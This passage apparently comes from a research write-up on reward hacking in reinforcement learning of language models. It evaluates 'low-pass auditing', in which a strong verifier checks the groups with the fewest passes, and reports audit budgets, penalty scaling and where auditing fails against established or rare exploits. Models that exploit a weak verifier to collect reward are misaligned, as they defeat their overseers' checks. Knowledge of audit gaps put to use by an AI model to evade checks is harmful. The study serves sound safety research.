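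The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. It was recorded before training for 16 of them and held in 13 of those. The three misses among the 16 ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%, each nearer the predicted side. The other three misses were among the only four runs in that part of the comparison with a heavier penalty of −11.5.

This is good evidence that the sign of the push matters, but many of the 39 runs repeat the same few designs with different seeds, in two environments, so they are not 39 independent tests. Li and colleagues also did not compare the predictions with a simple baseline.

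### A budget of 10% and a better score that trained worse

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first failed when the budget was too small. On the programming problems, checking 10% of passes left hacking at 40.2% and 45.0% in two seeds, and checking 20% reduced it to 0.12% and 0.27%. Li and colleagues had predicted both results from the sign of the hack mass. At 10%, there were too few reversed groups to outweigh the unchecked ones.

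Raising the penalty to −11.5 did not solve this. Hacking fell to 2% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by the end of the run and to 44.9% within ten steps of a continuation. This is probably because dividing by σ prevents a larger penalty from producing a larger advantage in a group whose passes are all hacks. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division did work, with 0.04% late hacking in one seed.

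Hack mass poorly predicted which rule would lead to fewer hacks. Li and colleagues designed a rule that could check only part of a group and used estimates of how many passes were hacks to decide how many to check. On saved rollouts, it gave a lower hack mass than low-pass auditing. In a run from step 120 with a 20% budget, it also gave a lower hack mass throughout training, yet 47.8% of late rollouts were hacks, compared with 31.3% for low-pass auditing.

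Low-pass auditing did not suppress hacking in that run, although the same budget had been enough when auditing began at step 80. Auditing may therefore need to start before a hack is well established.

The hack mass adds up advantages but ignores the scores they multiply, so it can fall without the model becoming less likely to hack. Li and colleagues estimated the direction in parameter space that makes hacking more likely and measured how far one update moved along it. The rule with the lower hack mass showed no detectable improvement on this measure. Checking only some of several similar hacks also added noise, because the update then depended on which ones the program happened to catch. Checking whole groups avoids this noise.

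### Rare exploits remain untested

All of these runs start after hacking has emerged. At a hack rate of 24%, a group of 16 contains about four hacks on average, so training has already reinforced the exploit. The runs therefore test whether checks can reverse a common hack. Deng and colleagues followed hacking from the start of training, but without audits.

In principle, low-pass auditing suits rare exploits well. On a prompt the model can't solve, a single exploit is the only pass in its group, so the group is among the first checked. In a group of 16, catching the exploit changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. Groups with a single honest solution would also be checked early and use up checks, but a correct verdict leaves the solution's advantage unchanged. If the budget covered every group with a single pass, training would never reinforce an exploit that appeared alone and that the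 strong verifier could recognize.

The strong verifier would have to be very reliable, though. If it wrongly rejected a lone honest solution, that solution would get −3.75, and the model would learn to avoid one of its few successes on a hard problem. Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong verifier, and in both of their environments it was practical to run on every pass. They have not tested low-pass auditing with a strong verifier that makes mistakes or is impractical to run that often.
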